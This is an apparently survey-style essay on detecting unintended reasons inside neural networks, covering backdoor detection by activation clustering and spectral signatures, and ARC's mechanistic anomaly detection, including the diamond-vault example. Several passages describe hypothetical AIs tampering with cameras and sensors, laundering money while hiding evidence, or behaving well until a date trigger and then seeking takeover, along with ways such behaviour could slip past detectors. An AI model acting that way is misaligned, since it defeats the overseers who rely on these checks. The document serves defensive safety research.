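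Their examples show how an unusual reason can differ from an unintended one. In ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, many pictures of cartons have a faint Chinese watermark. The watermark was the most relevant feature in the typical explanation for the carton class, so a detector that looks for unusual explanations would treat relying on it as normal. The outliers included pictures of cats sitting in cartons, where the cat had increased the network's confidence in the carton label. When the researchers added more Gaussians to the mixture, the cat pictures were assigned a separate one, which would make their explanation look typical too.

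A person found the watermark by examining the typical explanation. This would have been possible even if every carton image had the watermark, when GEORGE could not have helped. Relevance maps therefore have an advantage for detecting a proxy goal early, provided that the feature is recognizable and someone thinks to question it.

### Same label, different cause

Security researchers encountered a similar problem with *backdoors*, which are behaviors deliberately trained into a model that appear only when the input contains a trigger. *Detecting Backdoor Attacks on Deep Neural Networks by Activation Clustering* (Chen, Carvalho and colleagues, 2018) studies an example in which an attacker adds images of stop signs with a sticker on them to the training data, labeled as speed limits. The trained network reads ordinary signs correctly but reads a stop sign with the sticker as a speed limit.

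The "speed limit" class now contains two subgroups. The network gives both the same answer, which matches the training label, so a list of training errors would not reveal them. But the network classifies the real speed limit signs by their normal features and the others by the sticker. Chen and colleagues expected this difference to be visible in the activations.

With a backdoor, researchers know that triggered and ordinary outputs have different causes, because they planted the trigger and can check that removing it changes the output. Waterbirds doesn't provide this assurance, because landbirds on land and landbirds on water are different kinds of input, but a good network classifies both by the bird. *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection via Functional Attribution* (Lyons Keenan, Leckie and Erfani, 2026) compares outputs by their shared dependence on the model's weights. It uses backdoors as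 test cases because natural examples of abnormal reasoning are hard to obtain reliably.

### Splitting each class in two

Chen's method, *activation clustering*, trains a network on the suspect data and records the last hidden layer's activations for every training example. For each class, it then compresses each example's activations to ten numbers and divides the examples into two clusters with k-means, which assigns each point to the nearest cluster center.

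Activation clustering separated poisoned from clean handwritten digits with 99.97% accuracy when 10% of each class was poisoned, while clustering the raw pixels reached only 58.6%. Clustering the pixels reached 90.8% when 33% was poisoned, so a large enough group of poisoned examples can be fairly visible in the inputs alone. Activation clustering made no mistakes on traffic signs or on film reviews, where the trigger was a made-up signature.

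K-means always produces two clusters, even in a clean class. Chen and colleagues therefore needed a way to decide whether one of them was poisoned, and tested three measures on ten classes:

| Measure | Poisoned classes | Clean classes |
|---|---|---|
| Retraining score | 0–0.13 | 3.5–315.5 |
| Share of examples in the smaller cluster | 9–29% | 30–47% |
| Silhouette score | 0.09–0.33 | 0.07–0.11 |

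The retraining score was the most reliable. To compute it, the researchers trained a new network without a cluster and used that network to classify the cluster's examples. The score is the number of examples that kept their original label divided by the number assigned to the most common other class. Without the poisoned examples to learn from, a network usually recognizes a stop sign with a sticker as a stop sign, which gives a score near zero.

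Chen and colleagues also suggest summaries that let a person check a suspicious cluster. For images, they make a mosaic or an average picture. For the film reviews, they listed each cluster's main words. The poisoned cluster, which was supposed to contain negative reviews, had the signature at the top of its list, along with words such as "good" and "fun".

In their tests, the method also worked on classes with natural variety. When they merged the digits 7, 8 and 9 into one class and poisoned it, accuracy was still about 99.9%. They suggest that the network doesn't have to distinguish 7s from 8s if they share a label, but must still distinguish both from the class the poisoned images came from. However, GEORGE's cluster of crossed 7s shows that natural variants with the same label can also form separate clusters, so a separate cluster is not enough to show a separate cause.

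### Scoring examples along one direction

Tran, Li and Mądry (2018), in *Spectral Signatures in Backdoor Attacks*, don't divide a class into clusters. They look for the direction in which its activations vary most, and score each example by how far it lies from the average in that direction:

$$\tau_i = \big((R(x_i) - \bar R)\cdot v\big)^2$$

Here $R(x_i)$ is the list of activations for example $x_i$, $\bar R$ is the class average, and $v$ is the direction of greatest variance. The method removes the examples with the highest scores and retrains the network. It removes 1.5 times the assumed maximum number of poisoned examples in the class.

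They tested this on CIFAR-10, a dataset with 5,000 small training images in each of ten classes. The trigger was a single colored pixel or a small shape. In the eight attacks they highlight, adding 500 poisoned images to a class made the network give the attacker's answer on 90% or more of test images with the trigger. Removing the highest-scoring images left at most 7 of the 500. After retraining, the network gave the attacker's answer about as rarely as one trained without poisoned data. With 250 poisoned images, the method usually removed nearly all of them, but in one case it missed 57. It did not work on raw pixels, where the signal was too weak.

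The method works because a hidden group adds variance. Suppose that a share $\varepsilon$ of the class is poisoned and that the average activations of the poisoned and clean examples are a distance $\Delta$ apart. This gap adds $\varepsilon(1-\varepsilon)\Delta^2$ to the variance along the line between the two averages. If $\sigma^2$ is the most that either group varies in any direction, Tran and colleagues prove that the scores separate the groups almost completely when

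$$\Delta^2 \ge \frac{6\sigma^2}{\varepsilon}$$

The condition requires a gap of about 7.7 times $\sigma$ for a poisoned share of 10%, about 24 times for 1%, and about 173 times for a single image among 5,000. It is sufficient but not necessary, and the researchers did not try to find the smallest constant. Still, it shows why the method needs many examples with the same unintended reason, since one odd example barely affects the direction of greatest variance.

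The procedure also cannot detect whether a class contains a hidden group. It removes the same number of examples from clean classes as from poisoned ones. This did little harm on CIFAR-10, where accuracy on ordinary images stayed between 92% and 93%.

Researchers still use spectral signatures to look for backdoors. *Optimizing Spectral Signature in Code Backdoor Detection* (2025) applies them to models of program code, where poisoning 1% of the training data was enough for the attacks to succeed every time. *SCRUB-FL* (2026) uses them in federated learning, in which many participants train a shared model without pooling their data.

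### Reasons that nobody planted

These detectors are less suited to finding an unintended reason that a model picks up from data that hasn't been poisoned. Chen's retraining score works because poisoned examples have the wrong label, but a horse photograph with a source tag is labelled correctly. A network retrained without the tagged photographs would probably still classify most of them as horses, so the score would mark the cluster as legitimate even though the original classifier had used the tag. A person would have to look at the cluster, notice the tag and decide that it shouldn't matter.

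The clusters may also be less distinct when nobody planted the trigger. *Backdoor Vulnerabilities in Normally Trained Deep Learning Models* (2022) tested activation clustering on triggers found in unpoisoned models, and silhouette scores could not distinguish sets of images containing these triggers from clean sets.

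## How does mechanistic anomaly detection define a normal reason?

Clustering can separate outputs that have different causes, but a person must still inspect the clusters to decide which causes are acceptable. In mechanistic anomaly detection, the person supplies examples of acceptable behavior in advance. Developers assume that on these examples, called the *trusted set*, the model behaves as intended and for the intended reasons. A detector then flags any new output whose cause differs from the causes of the model's outputs on the trusted set.

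The idea comes from the Alignment Research Center (ARC), a nonprofit that does mostly theoretical research on keeping AI systems in line with human interests. Its founder, Paul Christiano, described it in ARC's *Mechanistic anomaly detection and ELK* (2022), which presents joint work with Mark Xu. To apply the idea exactly, researchers would need a definition of the reason for an output, and ARC was still looking for one in 2026.

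### The diamond in the vault

Suppose several cameras are pointed at a diamond in a vault, and an AI model predicts very accurately what they will show over the next hour. The owner uses the model to compare security plans, and picks one for which it predicts that the diamond will still be on camera. But the model could predict the same images for two different reasons: the diamond may really stay in the vault, or somebody may tamper with the cameras so that it only appears to.

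A model that predicts both cases accurately presumably computes something about what happens in the vault, so its internal computation should differ between the two cases. ARC calls the problem of extracting this information from the model *eliciting latent knowledge*, or ELK.

Christiano starts from situations in which the owner is confident that nobody tampered with anything. The predicted images in these situations follow a very specific pattern. Millions of pixels form a picture of a diamond, different cameras show consistent views of it, and it stays the same from one moment to the next. Christiano wants a *mechanistic* explanation of this pattern, which shows how the network's weights produce it from these inputs. If the model simulates physics, for example, the explanation might be that the cameras pick up light reflected from a stable arrangement of atoms. Saying that training rewarded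 accurate predictions is not enough, because that applies equally to accurate predictions of tampered cameras.

If a robber swaps the diamond for a fake between two frames of video, the picture doesn't change, but the explanation no longer applies, because the atoms did not stay where they were. The explanation would fail even if the fake matched the diamond atom for atom. A diamond's atoms normally stay in place because small disturbances can't dislodge them, whereas here a large disturbance happened to end with a matching arrangement. Christiano suggests that it may be impossible to steal the diamond and have it stay on camera for the normal reason. If the normal reason still held after everything the robber did, it would be fair to say that the robber hadn't stolen the diamond.

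### The abstract problem

In the general version, a function $f$ turns each input into a number. It combines the model with some property of the model's output, such as whether the predicted images show a diamond. $D$ is the trusted set, and $\mathbb{E}[f]$ is the average of $f$ over it. For a new input $x^*$, the question is how much of the difference

$$f(x^*) - \mathbb{E}[f]$$

comes from the reasons that make $f$ vary within $D$, and how much comes from something new.

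For example, a model that prices houses might have an average price of \$300,000 on the trusted set and price a new house at \$450,000. If size and location explain the variation in the trusted set and also account for \$140,000 of the extra \$150,000, the model is probably working normally. If they account for only \$20,000, most of the difference has another source, and a detector should flag the output even if \$450,000 is the right price.

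Ordinary anomaly detection looks for unusual inputs, but a model can process an unusual input by its normal mechanism. In a 2023 interview with the podcaster Daniel Filan, Xu gave the example of a model that has learned to add. If it receives two numbers larger than any in its training data and adds them by the same algorithm it used in training, mechanistic anomaly detection should not flag the result.

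An ordinary input can also set off an abnormal mechanism. Filan imagined an AI system that checks the date each day, behaves well until day 50 and then tries to take over the world. Training covers only the first 40 days. Xu answered that any explanation of the system's good behavior in training has to include the fact that the date check always gave the same result. On day 50 the result changes and the explanation fails, even if nobody can tell what the system is about to do. Xu acknowledged that the same logic could flag a harmless model the first time it sees the year 2024.

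Lyons Keenan and colleagues assume that the person running the detector has the model's weights and a trusted set, but knows nothing about how the model was made, so the trusted set is the only available definition of normal. If a spurious feature influences the model throughout the trusted set, relying on that feature counts as normal, as with the watermark on the carton pictures.

### A circuit with two reasons

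*Algorithmic Bayesian Epistemology* (Neyman, 2024) gives a much smaller example, a circuit that takes three positive integers $a$, $b$ and $c$ and outputs 1 if $\max(a,b) = \max(b,c)$.

The circuit usually outputs 1 because $b$ is the largest number, which happens for about a third of random inputs. With (3, 8, 5), for example, both maximums are 8. But the circuit also outputs 1 whenever $a = c$, which is very rare if the numbers come from a wide range. With (7, 2, 7), both maximums are 7. The 1 is correct in both cases, and you can't tell from the output which reason applied.

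Neyman imagines an estimator that predicts the circuit's output using only the arguments someone gives it. Suppose the only argument is a proof that the circuit outputs 1 whenever $b$ is at least as large as $a$ and $c$. For (3, 8, 5), the estimate is 1. For (7, 2, 7), it is close to 0, because the proof does not cover the case $a = c$ and two unrelated numbers rarely match. The circuit outputs 1 anyway, and the gap between the estimate and the output shows that it did not do so for the usual reason.

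Neyman applies the same test to a financial assistant that earns a high reward if it makes a profit and passes a check for legal compliance. It could earn that reward by trading well, or by laundering money and hiding the evidence. If it only traded honestly in the trusted set, an explanation of its high rewards there should not predict a high reward for laundering. The detector would flag a high reward that the explanation does not predict.

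A person can write the proof in the circuit example, but nobody can write one for a large neural network. Neyman therefore proposes learning the explanation during training by gradient descent, the same procedure that trains the network.

The estimator is hypothetical too, and Neyman's own results limit what it could be like. Ideally, the estimate for a circuit would equal the average of the estimates with one input bit fixed at 0 and at 1. A proof of how often the circuit outputs 1 should also be able to settle the estimate. Neyman found an efficient algorithm with both properties. But no efficient algorithm can have both and also keep every estimate between 0 and 1, unless P and PP, two classes of computational problem, are the same. Most computer scientists believe they are different. Any practical estimator will therefore have to lack at least one of these three properties, perhaps by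 sometimes returning a probability above 1.

### Leaving out the rare reasons

Even with a carefully chosen trusted set, the best explanation of the model's behavior may include some tampering, because the model may treat tampering as a small possibility. The developer doesn't know which parts of the explanation are bad, but may be able to put an upper limit on how much of the behavior they account for. ARC proposes using this limit as follows:

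1. Find an explanation of why the diamond usually appears safe on the training examples.
2. Choose a number $\varepsilon$ larger than the share of the behavior that comes from bad reasons.
3. Consider every *sub-explanation*, which includes some of the mechanisms in the explanation and ignores the others. Keep each one that still explains at least $1-\varepsilon$ of the behavior in training.
4. For a new input on which the diamond appears safe, find the remaining sub-explanation that accounts for the least of this result. If it fails to explain the result, flag the input.

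If the reasons never overlap and reason $k$ has probability $p_k$ in training, step 3 keeps every set of reasons $S$ for which

$$\sum_{k \in S} p_k \;\ge\; (1-\varepsilon)\sum_{k} p_k$$

Suppose the diamond can appear safe for four reasons, with the made-up shares below. With $\varepsilon = 1\%$, a set of reasons has to cover at least 99% of the training cases. It can leave out tampering, but leaving out the alarm would reduce its coverage to 97.5%. If the diamond appears safe on a new input because of tampering, the set without tampering doesn't explain why, so the procedure flags the input. If the locked door is the reason, every permitted set includes it and the input passes. The developer never has to say which of the four reasons is tampering.

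| Reason the diamond appears safe | Share in training | $\varepsilon = 0.3\%$ | $\varepsilon = 1\%$ | $\varepsilon = 3\%$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody tries to steal it | 90% | Pass | Pass | Pass |
| A locked door stops the robber | 7% | Pass | Pass | Pass |
| An alarm scares the robber away | 2.5% | Pass | Pass | Flag |
| Somebody tampers with the cameras | 0.5% | Pass | Flag | Flag |

An $\varepsilon$ below the true share of tampering lets tampering through, and an $\varepsilon$ that is too large causes false alarms.

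When each input has a single reason, the procedure in effect flags every reason whose share is $\varepsilon$ or less. The result depends on how finely the explanation divides the reasons. If it listed ten kinds of lock separately, each responsible for 0.7% of the cases, the procedure would flag them all at an $\varepsilon$ of 1%. Christiano gives an extreme example in which a billion equally important mechanisms keep the diamond in view and $\varepsilon$ is one in a billion. The procedure then can't distinguish any one of them from tampering. Christiano considers these false alarms manageable, since developers could make $\varepsilon$ smaller or have the AI choose plans that work for the usual reasons in roughly the usual proportions.

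The definition also has to limit what counts as a sub-explanation. Christiano wants choosing a sub-explanation to be like picking terms out of a sum. If sub-explanations could include or exclude any individual input, there would always be one that excluded only $x^*$, and the procedure would flag every input.

### Good solutions that are new

A more serious problem arises when the AI has to do something good that it has never done before. Suppose nobody tried to steal the diamond in any of the training examples. Then a robber arrives, and the AI stops the theft with a clever defense. The diamond stays on camera for a reason that never occurred in training. The same would be true if the AI had tampered with the cameras, so a detector that flags every new mechanism would flag both.

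Xu thinks false alarms would be tolerable if new cases come from the same distribution as the trusted set. With a million trusted examples, a developer could flag every mechanism not found among them and expect about one false alarm per million new cases. That seems too optimistic if many harmless mechanisms are rare. If 1,000 harmless mechanisms each occur in one case per million, about 37% of them would be missing from the trusted examples, and the detector would raise about 370 false alarms per million new cases. People might still have time to check them all, and could add the harmless mechanisms to the trusted set.

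More examples from the old conditions don't help when conditions change, such as when the first robber turns up. Filan raised the case of a devil who appears and will spare the diamond only if the AI wins a game of chess. Xu agreed that playing chess is probably a different mechanism from building walls. Xu said the goal is for the diamond to appear on camera "for the normal reason" but to be in the vault "for any reason."

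ARC separates these by adding a second sensor, a pressure plate under the diamond. Suppose the diamond is present in half of the training cases. The camera shows it in those cases, and the plate registers its weight. Both sensors are then positive in 50% of cases, rather than the 25% expected if they were independent, because the diamond is their common cause.

The revised test still uses only sub-explanations that account for nearly all the behavior in training, say 99.9% of the variance. On a new input, a sub-explanation must now also explain each sensor's reading separately. The detector then checks whether any sub-explanation that meets both conditions leaves the combination of the two readings unexplained.

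If the AI protects the diamond by building a wall, the sub-explanation has to include the wall to explain why the camera shows a diamond. It also has to include the link from the diamond to both sensors, because this link accounts for nearly all of their agreement in training. Together, the wall and the link imply that both sensors will be positive, so nothing remains unexplained and the plan passes, even though the AI has never built a wall before.

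If the AI tampers with both the camera and the plate, the sub-explanation can attribute each false reading to the tampering that caused it. But simultaneous false readings on both sensors were extremely rare in training, so the sub-explanation can leave out that combination and still explain 99.9% of the variance. It then doesn't explain why the sensors agree, so the detector flags the plan.

Xu illustrated the difference with five levers that cost \$1 each to pull. The first three together build a wall that stops the robber, the fourth switches on one sensor, and the fifth the other. A search for the cheapest way to make both sensors positive would pull the last two levers for \$2. With the revised test, it would have to build the wall for \$3.

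Filan objected that the AI's aim of making the diamond seem present could itself be a common cause of both false readings. Xu replied that a proper explanation would have to cover how the AI manipulated each sensor, but admitted that this part of the theory was confusing. The disagreement is hard to settle without knowing how detailed an explanation has to be. ARC had already largely set aside the two-sensor idea in 2022 until it understood explanations better.

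### A former ARC researcher's doubts

Matolcsi (2025), who worked on the program at ARC, argues in *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection* that its most basic problem is that nobody there had a working algorithm, or even an idea of what one would look like. This makes it hard to say how often the method would raise false alarms. In one of Matolcsi's examples, a robber sends a swarm of nanobots and the AI shoots them down with its own swarm, so that the diamond drops back into place. It is unclear whether the diamond then stayed in the vault for the usual reason. Other ARC researchers expected false alarms only in outlandish situations like this, while Matolcsi expected them whenever a robber used a slightly different drill.

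By then, ARC's proposed solution relied on tampering being fragile. Deleting half of an honest AI's actions may let the robber succeed, but all the cameras will show that the diamond is gone. If half of a tampering AI's actions are missing, one camera may show a diamond while another shows an empty vault. A detector could therefore use the model to predict what would happen if the AI carried out only some of its plan, and look for contradictions between the cameras.

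Matolcsi likes the idea but doubts it would be reliable. An AI could hire people to do the tampering, and removing half of its own actions might then stop the whole scheme without producing a contradiction. Honest plans could also fail the test. If the robber is trying to tamper with the cameras and the AI is defending them, deleting half of the AI's actions leaves some cameras showing the truth and others not. ARC had no solution to this. Checking every subset of a plan would also take far too long, since a plan with 30 actions has more than a billion subsets. Matolcsi expects an efficient search could get around this. It is also unclear how the proposal would use ARC's theory of explanations.

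Because it is hard to say what counts as an anomaly, ARC often works on an easier problem, *safe distillation*. Developers have a slow model that they trust and train a fast one to give the same answers. An anomaly is any case where the fast model's answer differs from the slow model's, and the detector has to find it without running the slow model. Matolcsi is pessimistic even about this. A chess network and a search of all possible continuations may often choose the same move, but it is hard to imagine which parts of the network would correspond to which parts of the search.

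Matolcsi's doubts about deception bear most directly on proxy goals. Christiano hoped to detect a model that behaves well in training only because doing so serves some other aim. Such a model's answers in training depend on what it has worked out about the world, but its decision to answer honestly stays the same. When it starts giving false answers, that decision has changed, and a detector might recognize the change as a new mechanism. Matolcsi points out that one could equally say the model is acting for its usual reason, since it always does whatever will gain it the most power in the long run. It may also have done small subversive things in training, in which case giving false answers later is not entirely new behavior.

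Both descriptions are accurate, so whether the detector flags the betrayal depends on how detailed a reason has to be. The betrayal looks normal if reasons are broad, but if they are detailed, the detector will also flag many harmless responses to new situations. Matolcsi doesn't see why any level of detail would avoid both problems. The CoinRun agent raises a similar difficulty without any deception. It ran to the right in training and kept doing so after the coin had moved, so a detector that used the training levels as its standard for normal behavior might detect no change in how the agent chose its moves.

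### The program in 2026

ARC's original plan had three parts: define what an explanation is, find explanations for a model's important behaviors, and check whether a particular output occurred because of a given explanation. In ARC's *Can we efficiently explain model behaviors?*, Christiano identified the second part, finding explanations, as the main technical risk. The explanations would not have to make sense to people, which makes finding them easier than much of interpretability research. Christiano hoped that a search could find them alongside the model's training, using no more computation than the training itself. ARC was also unsure whether two mechanisms could differ without any efficient way to tell them apart, and explored this question using tests for prime numbers.

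Xu told Filan in 2023 that most likely none of it would work. If it did work, Xu expected it to handle new situations as well as familiar ones.

Anomaly detection has since become a minor part of ARC's research. In *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research* (2026), ARC researcher Mike Winer lists it as optional in the organization's plan and writes that it has mostly been set aside for now. According to Winer, nobody has turned the idea into a well-defined mathematical conjecture, let alone found serious evidence for it. Some colleagues remain optimistic, and Winer thinks a working version would solve both deceptive alignment and reward hacking.

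ARC now focuses on estimating a network's average behavior from its weights, without running it on sample inputs. For one simple kind of network with random weights, ARC's algorithm is more efficient than sampling. ARC wants to use this approach to estimate how often a trained model would cause a catastrophe, even if it never did so in testing, and then train the model to lower that estimate.

Christiano returned to ARC as executive director in August 2026, after serving as head of safety at the US government's main AI agency. Christiano and Wiblin (2026), in *One of AI’s most careful thinkers finally sounds the alarm*, describe ARC's work as a theoretical backup plan in case today's alignment methods fail completely. In *Returning to ARC* (2026), Christiano gives ARC about a 10% chance of achieving its most ambitious goals before AI makes its researchers obsolete. He thinks there is less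 than a 50% chance that finding explanations is practical, and that if the approach is going to fail, there is a good chance this will be clear within 6 to 12 months. In October, he again put ARC's chance of success closer to 10% than 50%, according to BetaKit's *Pioneering safety researcher Paul Christiano unpacks AI’s “dangerous moment”* (2026).

These odds are for finding explanations and using them to predict behavior. A detector of abnormal reasons would need a further step, so the chance of getting one this way is presumably lower. In the discussion under *Returning to ARC*, Christiano says that ARC can't yet fully explain even the simplest trained networks.

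Some of what people want from anomaly detection might not require a definition of a normal reason. Christiano suggests that developers could use a good enough estimator to predict how likely investigators would be to find something horribly wrong if they looked into an incident. The estimate should jump when a model starts trying to take over. But this would not work if the model could also fool the investigators. Developers would then need to refer to the causes of what they observe, as in the problem of the diamond and the cameras. *Returning to ARC* acknowledges that ARC has spent little time on this recently.

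Experiments can go ahead without a theory of explanation. Christiano recommended backdoors as a first test in 2022. A harder test would use differences in a model's reasons that nobody planted. For instance, when a language model writes a story in which a character answers a question wrongly, the model may lack the answer, or it may have the answer but treat the character as ignorant. Such experiments need a simpler substitute for a full explanation. A footnote in *Towards a Law of Iterated Expectations for Heuristic Estimators* (2024) mentions the possibility of modeling the activations at a single layer and looking for inputs whose activations fall outside the usual distribution.

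## When does an unintended reason leave a trace before any error?

Subgroup inference and mechanistic anomaly detection can find an unintended reason only if it leaves a trace, meaning that activations differ between examples where the reason affects the model's behavior and examples where it doesn't. The two methods look for this difference in different places.

| | Subgroup inference | Mechanistic anomaly detection |
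|---|---|---|
| What it compares | Examples in a class, with each other | New examples, with the trusted set |
| What counts as normal | Nothing in particular | Whatever the model does on the trusted set |
| Examples needed at once | A whole dataset | One (online) or a batch (offline) |
| Usual next step | Retrain with the clusters as groups | Flag the output so that someone can withhold or investigate it |

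In *Concrete empirical research projects in mechanistic anomaly detection*, Erik Jenner describes a model's behavior on trusted inputs as normal "by assumption". With clustering, a person judges whether that behavior is normal instead of assuming it is.

How accurate the method has to be depends on what its output is used for. Rough clusters were good enough for GEORGE's retraining, but if a developer had raised an alarm for every image in its cluster for waterbirds on land, about four in five alarms would have been false.

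Some proposals combine the two methods. Sohoni and colleagues suggest using clusters, together with a small set of examples known to be correctly labelled, to find mislabelled training examples. If a cluster contains very few examples from that set, its labels are probably wrong.

### Judging one input or a whole batch

Johnston and colleagues define the two settings for anomaly detection. In *online* detection, the detector learns only from the trusted set and then judges each new input alone. In *offline* detection, it also learns from a batch of unlabelled new inputs. Offline detection suits a developer who can tolerate some bad outputs while improving the detector. If the first bad output could do serious harm, the developer needs online detection.

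A batch can reveal a shift that is too small to notice in a single example. Suppose an unintended reason shifts one feature by one standard deviation in half the inputs of a batch of 100. The batch's average then moves by half a standard deviation, about five times its typical chance variation. But a harmless change in the inputs could move the average just as much.

Several offline detectors resemble clustering. One that Johnston and colleagues tested starts by fitting one Gaussian distribution to the trusted examples and another to the new inputs. It then repeatedly reassigns the new inputs between the two distributions and refits both. Another detector rescales the activations so that trusted examples vary equally in every direction, then looks for directions in which the new inputs vary more. This is similar to the search for spectral signatures.

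Lyons Keenan and colleagues use UMAP, as GEORGE does, but put trusted and new examples on the same map. Examples lie close together if their outputs depend on the model's weights in similar ways. A new example's score is its average distance to the ten nearest trusted examples. Two examples can look similar merely because the model assigns them to the same class, so they treat such pairs as infinitely far apart before drawing the map.

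### What a gap in error rates guarantees

GEORGE is based on the premise that a gap in accuracy between subgroups implies a difference in the model's activations. We can make this premise exact for two subgroups with the same correct label, such as waterbirds on water and waterbirds on land.

Let $P_0$ and $P_1$ be the distributions of the two subgroups' activations at the penultimate layer. The final layer turns each list of activations into a class, so there is a fixed set $B$ of activations that it classifies as "landbird". For waterbirds, these are exactly the errors. Each subgroup's error rate is therefore the probability that its activations fall in $B$, and

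$$|\text{err}_0 - \text{err}_1| = |P_0(B) - P_1(B)| \;\le\; \sup_E |P_0(E) - P_1(E)| = d_{TV}(P_0, P_1)$$

The quantity on the right is the *total variation distance*, the largest difference between the probabilities that the two distributions give to the same event. It is 0 if the distributions are identical and 1 if they don't overlap. *Inherent Tradeoffs in Learning Fair Representations* (Zhao and Gordon, 2019) proves the same inequality for a network's predictions, and it also holds for errors when the correct label is the same for everyone.

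If a network correctly classifies 97% of waterbirds on water and 63% of waterbirds on land, the gap is 34 percentage points, so the distance between the two distributions is at least 0.34.

The inequality can fail for subgroups with different labels. A classifier that labels every bird "landbird" is right about all the landbirds and wrong about all the waterbirds, even if its activations never change. Zhao and Gordon found a milder case in census data. They trained a network to predict who earned more than \$50,000 while discouraging it from encoding gender. In the strictest setting, the shares of men and women it predicted to be high earners were within 3 percentage points, yet its error rates for the two groups still differed by 11 points. This was possible because 31% of the men and 11% of the women were actually high earners.

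A distance of 0.34 is a weak trace. If waterbirds are equally often on water and on land, the best possible guesser, using only the activations, would correctly tell which one a waterbird is on with probability $(1 + d_{TV})/2$. At a distance of 0.34 that is 67%, compared with 50% for guessing at random.

Anyone who knows which outputs are wrong can do equally well without looking at the activations, by guessing "land" whenever the network made an error. In an example from Sohoni and colleagues, a class has two equally large subgroups, and the network is 90% accurate on the first and 60% accurate on the second. The first subgroup then makes up 60% of the correct outputs, and the second makes up 80% of the incorrect ones. The inequality therefore guarantees no more separation than a list of errors provides.

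If the error rates are equal, the inequality doesn't constrain the distance, which can be anywhere from 0 to 1. This is the case on the training images when a network classifies them all correctly, as Sagawa's did, even if its error rates differ widely on new images.

### Traces that nothing guarantees

A network can separate subgroups on which it makes no errors, as happened with the benign lesions with and without a colored patch. *Are Neurons Actually Collapsed?* (Yang, Steinhardt and Hu, 2023) shows a more extreme case. They merged the ten classes of CIFAR-10 into five pairs and trained a network on the five labels until its activations for images with the same label had almost collapsed onto one another. Clustering the tiny remaining differences recovered the original ten classes. Total variation distance depends on how much two groups overlap, not how far apart they are, so even groups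 that are very close together have a distance of 1 if they don't overlap.

This is encouraging for early detection, but it also shows that networks retain information that their training labels never required.

Whether clusters appear also depends on the network's design. On handwritten digits, Sohoni and colleagues found that a simple convolutional network, which scans an image for local patterns, clearly separated the digits within a class, while a plain fully connected network separated them much less. A developer who finds no clusters therefore can't conclude that the network has only one reason for its outputs.

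### Measuring how unusual an example is

To turn a difference in activations into an anomaly score, many researchers use the *Mahalanobis distance*. It measures how far an example lies from the trusted average, relative to how much the trusted examples vary in that direction:

$$d(x) = \sqrt{(x-\mu)^T \Sigma^{-1} (x-\mu)}$$

Here $x$ is the list of activations for the new example and $\mu$ is the trusted average. $\Sigma$ is the covariance matrix, which contains how much each feature varies over the trusted set and how the features vary together. According to *Why is the Mahalanobis Distance Effective for Anomaly Detection?* (2020), the Mahalanobis distance works better on image classifiers than straight-line distance, and a version that ignores the class labels does about as well as the original.

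Suppose a bird classifier computes two features. One is positive if the bird is shaped like a waterbird and negative if it is shaped like a landbird. The other is positive for a water background and negative for land. Over the trusted set, each has an average of 0 and a variance of 1, and their correlation is 0.9. (You would get exactly these numbers by coding each feature as 1 or −1, with equally many birds of each kind and 95% of backgrounds matching the bird.) Then

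$$\Sigma = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & 0.9 \\ 0.9 & 1 \end{pmatrix}, \qquad \Sigma^{-1} = \frac{1}{0.19}\begin{pmatrix} 1 & -0.9 \\ -0.9 & 1 \end{pmatrix}$$

A gull in a forest is at (1, −1), so its squared distance is (1 + 0.9 + 0.9 + 1)/0.19 = 20 and its distance is about 4.5. A gull over the ocean is at (1, 1), so its squared distance is (1 − 0.9 − 0.9 + 1)/0.19 ≈ 1.05 and its distance is about 1.0. Both points are the same straight-line distance from the average, but the gull in the forest gets a much higher score because bird and background rarely disagree in the trusted set.

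Two networks could both compute these features, with one basing its answer only on the bird's shape and the other only on the background. Their activations are the same, so the detector gives each photograph the same score in both networks. It flags the gull in the forest even in the network that uses shape, which classifies the gull correctly for the right reason. When the network that uses the background classifies the gull over the ocean correctly for the wrong reason, the detector doesn't flag it.

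The score in this example detects an unusual combination of features, regardless of which feature the network then uses. What a detector can reveal about a proxy therefore depends largely on how often the network relied on that proxy in the trusted set.

### The proxy is active on some trusted examples

About a fifth of the horse photographs had a source tag, and the Fisher vector classifier used it. Suppose a model has one feature that is 1 when the tag is present and 0 otherwise, and the tag appears in a fraction $r$ of the trusted examples. The feature's mean is $r$ and its variance is $r(1-r)$, so the Mahalanobis distance along this feature is $\sqrt{(1-r)/r}$ for a tagged photograph and $\sqrt{r/(1-r)}$ for an untagged one.

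| Share of trusted examples with the tag | Distance, tagged | Distance, untagged |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 9.9 | 0.1 |
| 20% | 2.0 | 0.5 |
| 50% | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| 90% | 0.3 | 3.0 |

When 20% of the trusted examples have the tag, a tagged photograph is only slightly unusual, and variation in the other features can hide the difference. With 100 other independent Gaussian features, the squared distance of an ordinary example averages 100 and typically varies by about 14. The tag adds only 4, which is too small to distinguish from this variation. If 1% of the trusted examples had the tag, it would add 99, which is large enough to stand out.

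If most of the trusted examples have the tag, the detector gives higher scores to photographs without it. It therefore treats as anomalies the examples on which the model has to use the horse.

Clustering works best where the anomaly score is weakest. The variance $r(1-r)$ is largest when half the examples have the tag. A large group with a clear difference is also easy to separate, as with the colored patches on the benign lesions. If the proxy is very rare, a clustering algorithm may not form a separate cluster for it.

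A developer can therefore cluster the trusted set before using it to define normal behavior. If a person recognizes the tag in one of the clusters and removes that cluster's photographs, the detector will treat the tag as new the next time it appears. This could happen before the model makes a visible error, as long as the trusted set contains examples both with and without the proxy.

### The proxy is active on no trusted examples

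Anomaly detection is best suited to an unintended reason that never occurs in the trusted set. A backdoor is the standard example, provided the trusted set contains no triggers. Clustering the trusted set can't reveal the backdoor, because the set has no second group. But when an input contains the trigger, its activations may move in a direction in which trusted examples hardly vary, which produces a high anomaly score even if the output is correct.

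In *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from "Quirky" Language Models*, Mallen, Brumley and colleagues (2023) trained language models to answer correctly when a prompt contained the name Alice and to use a faulty rule when it contained Bob. For questions about whether one sentence contradicts another, the faulty rule was to check the second sentence for words such as "not" or "never". A second sentence with "not" in it often does contradict the first, and the model then gives the same correct answer for Alice and Bob. A detector that flags the answer to the Bob prompt in such a case has found an unintended reason behind a correct answer.

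Whether a detector can pick up a new mechanism before any error depends a lot on how it treats directions that the trusted examples never use. The variance in those directions is zero, so the Mahalanobis distance isn't defined. For one of their offline detectors, Johnston and colleagues had too few examples for the number of features, so they kept only the directions in which the trusted examples varied. This discarded any sign of a new mechanism outside those directions. For another detector, they instead used a sparse autoencoder, which breaks activations into many features of which only a few are active at a time, and counted the active features that had never appeared in the trusted set.

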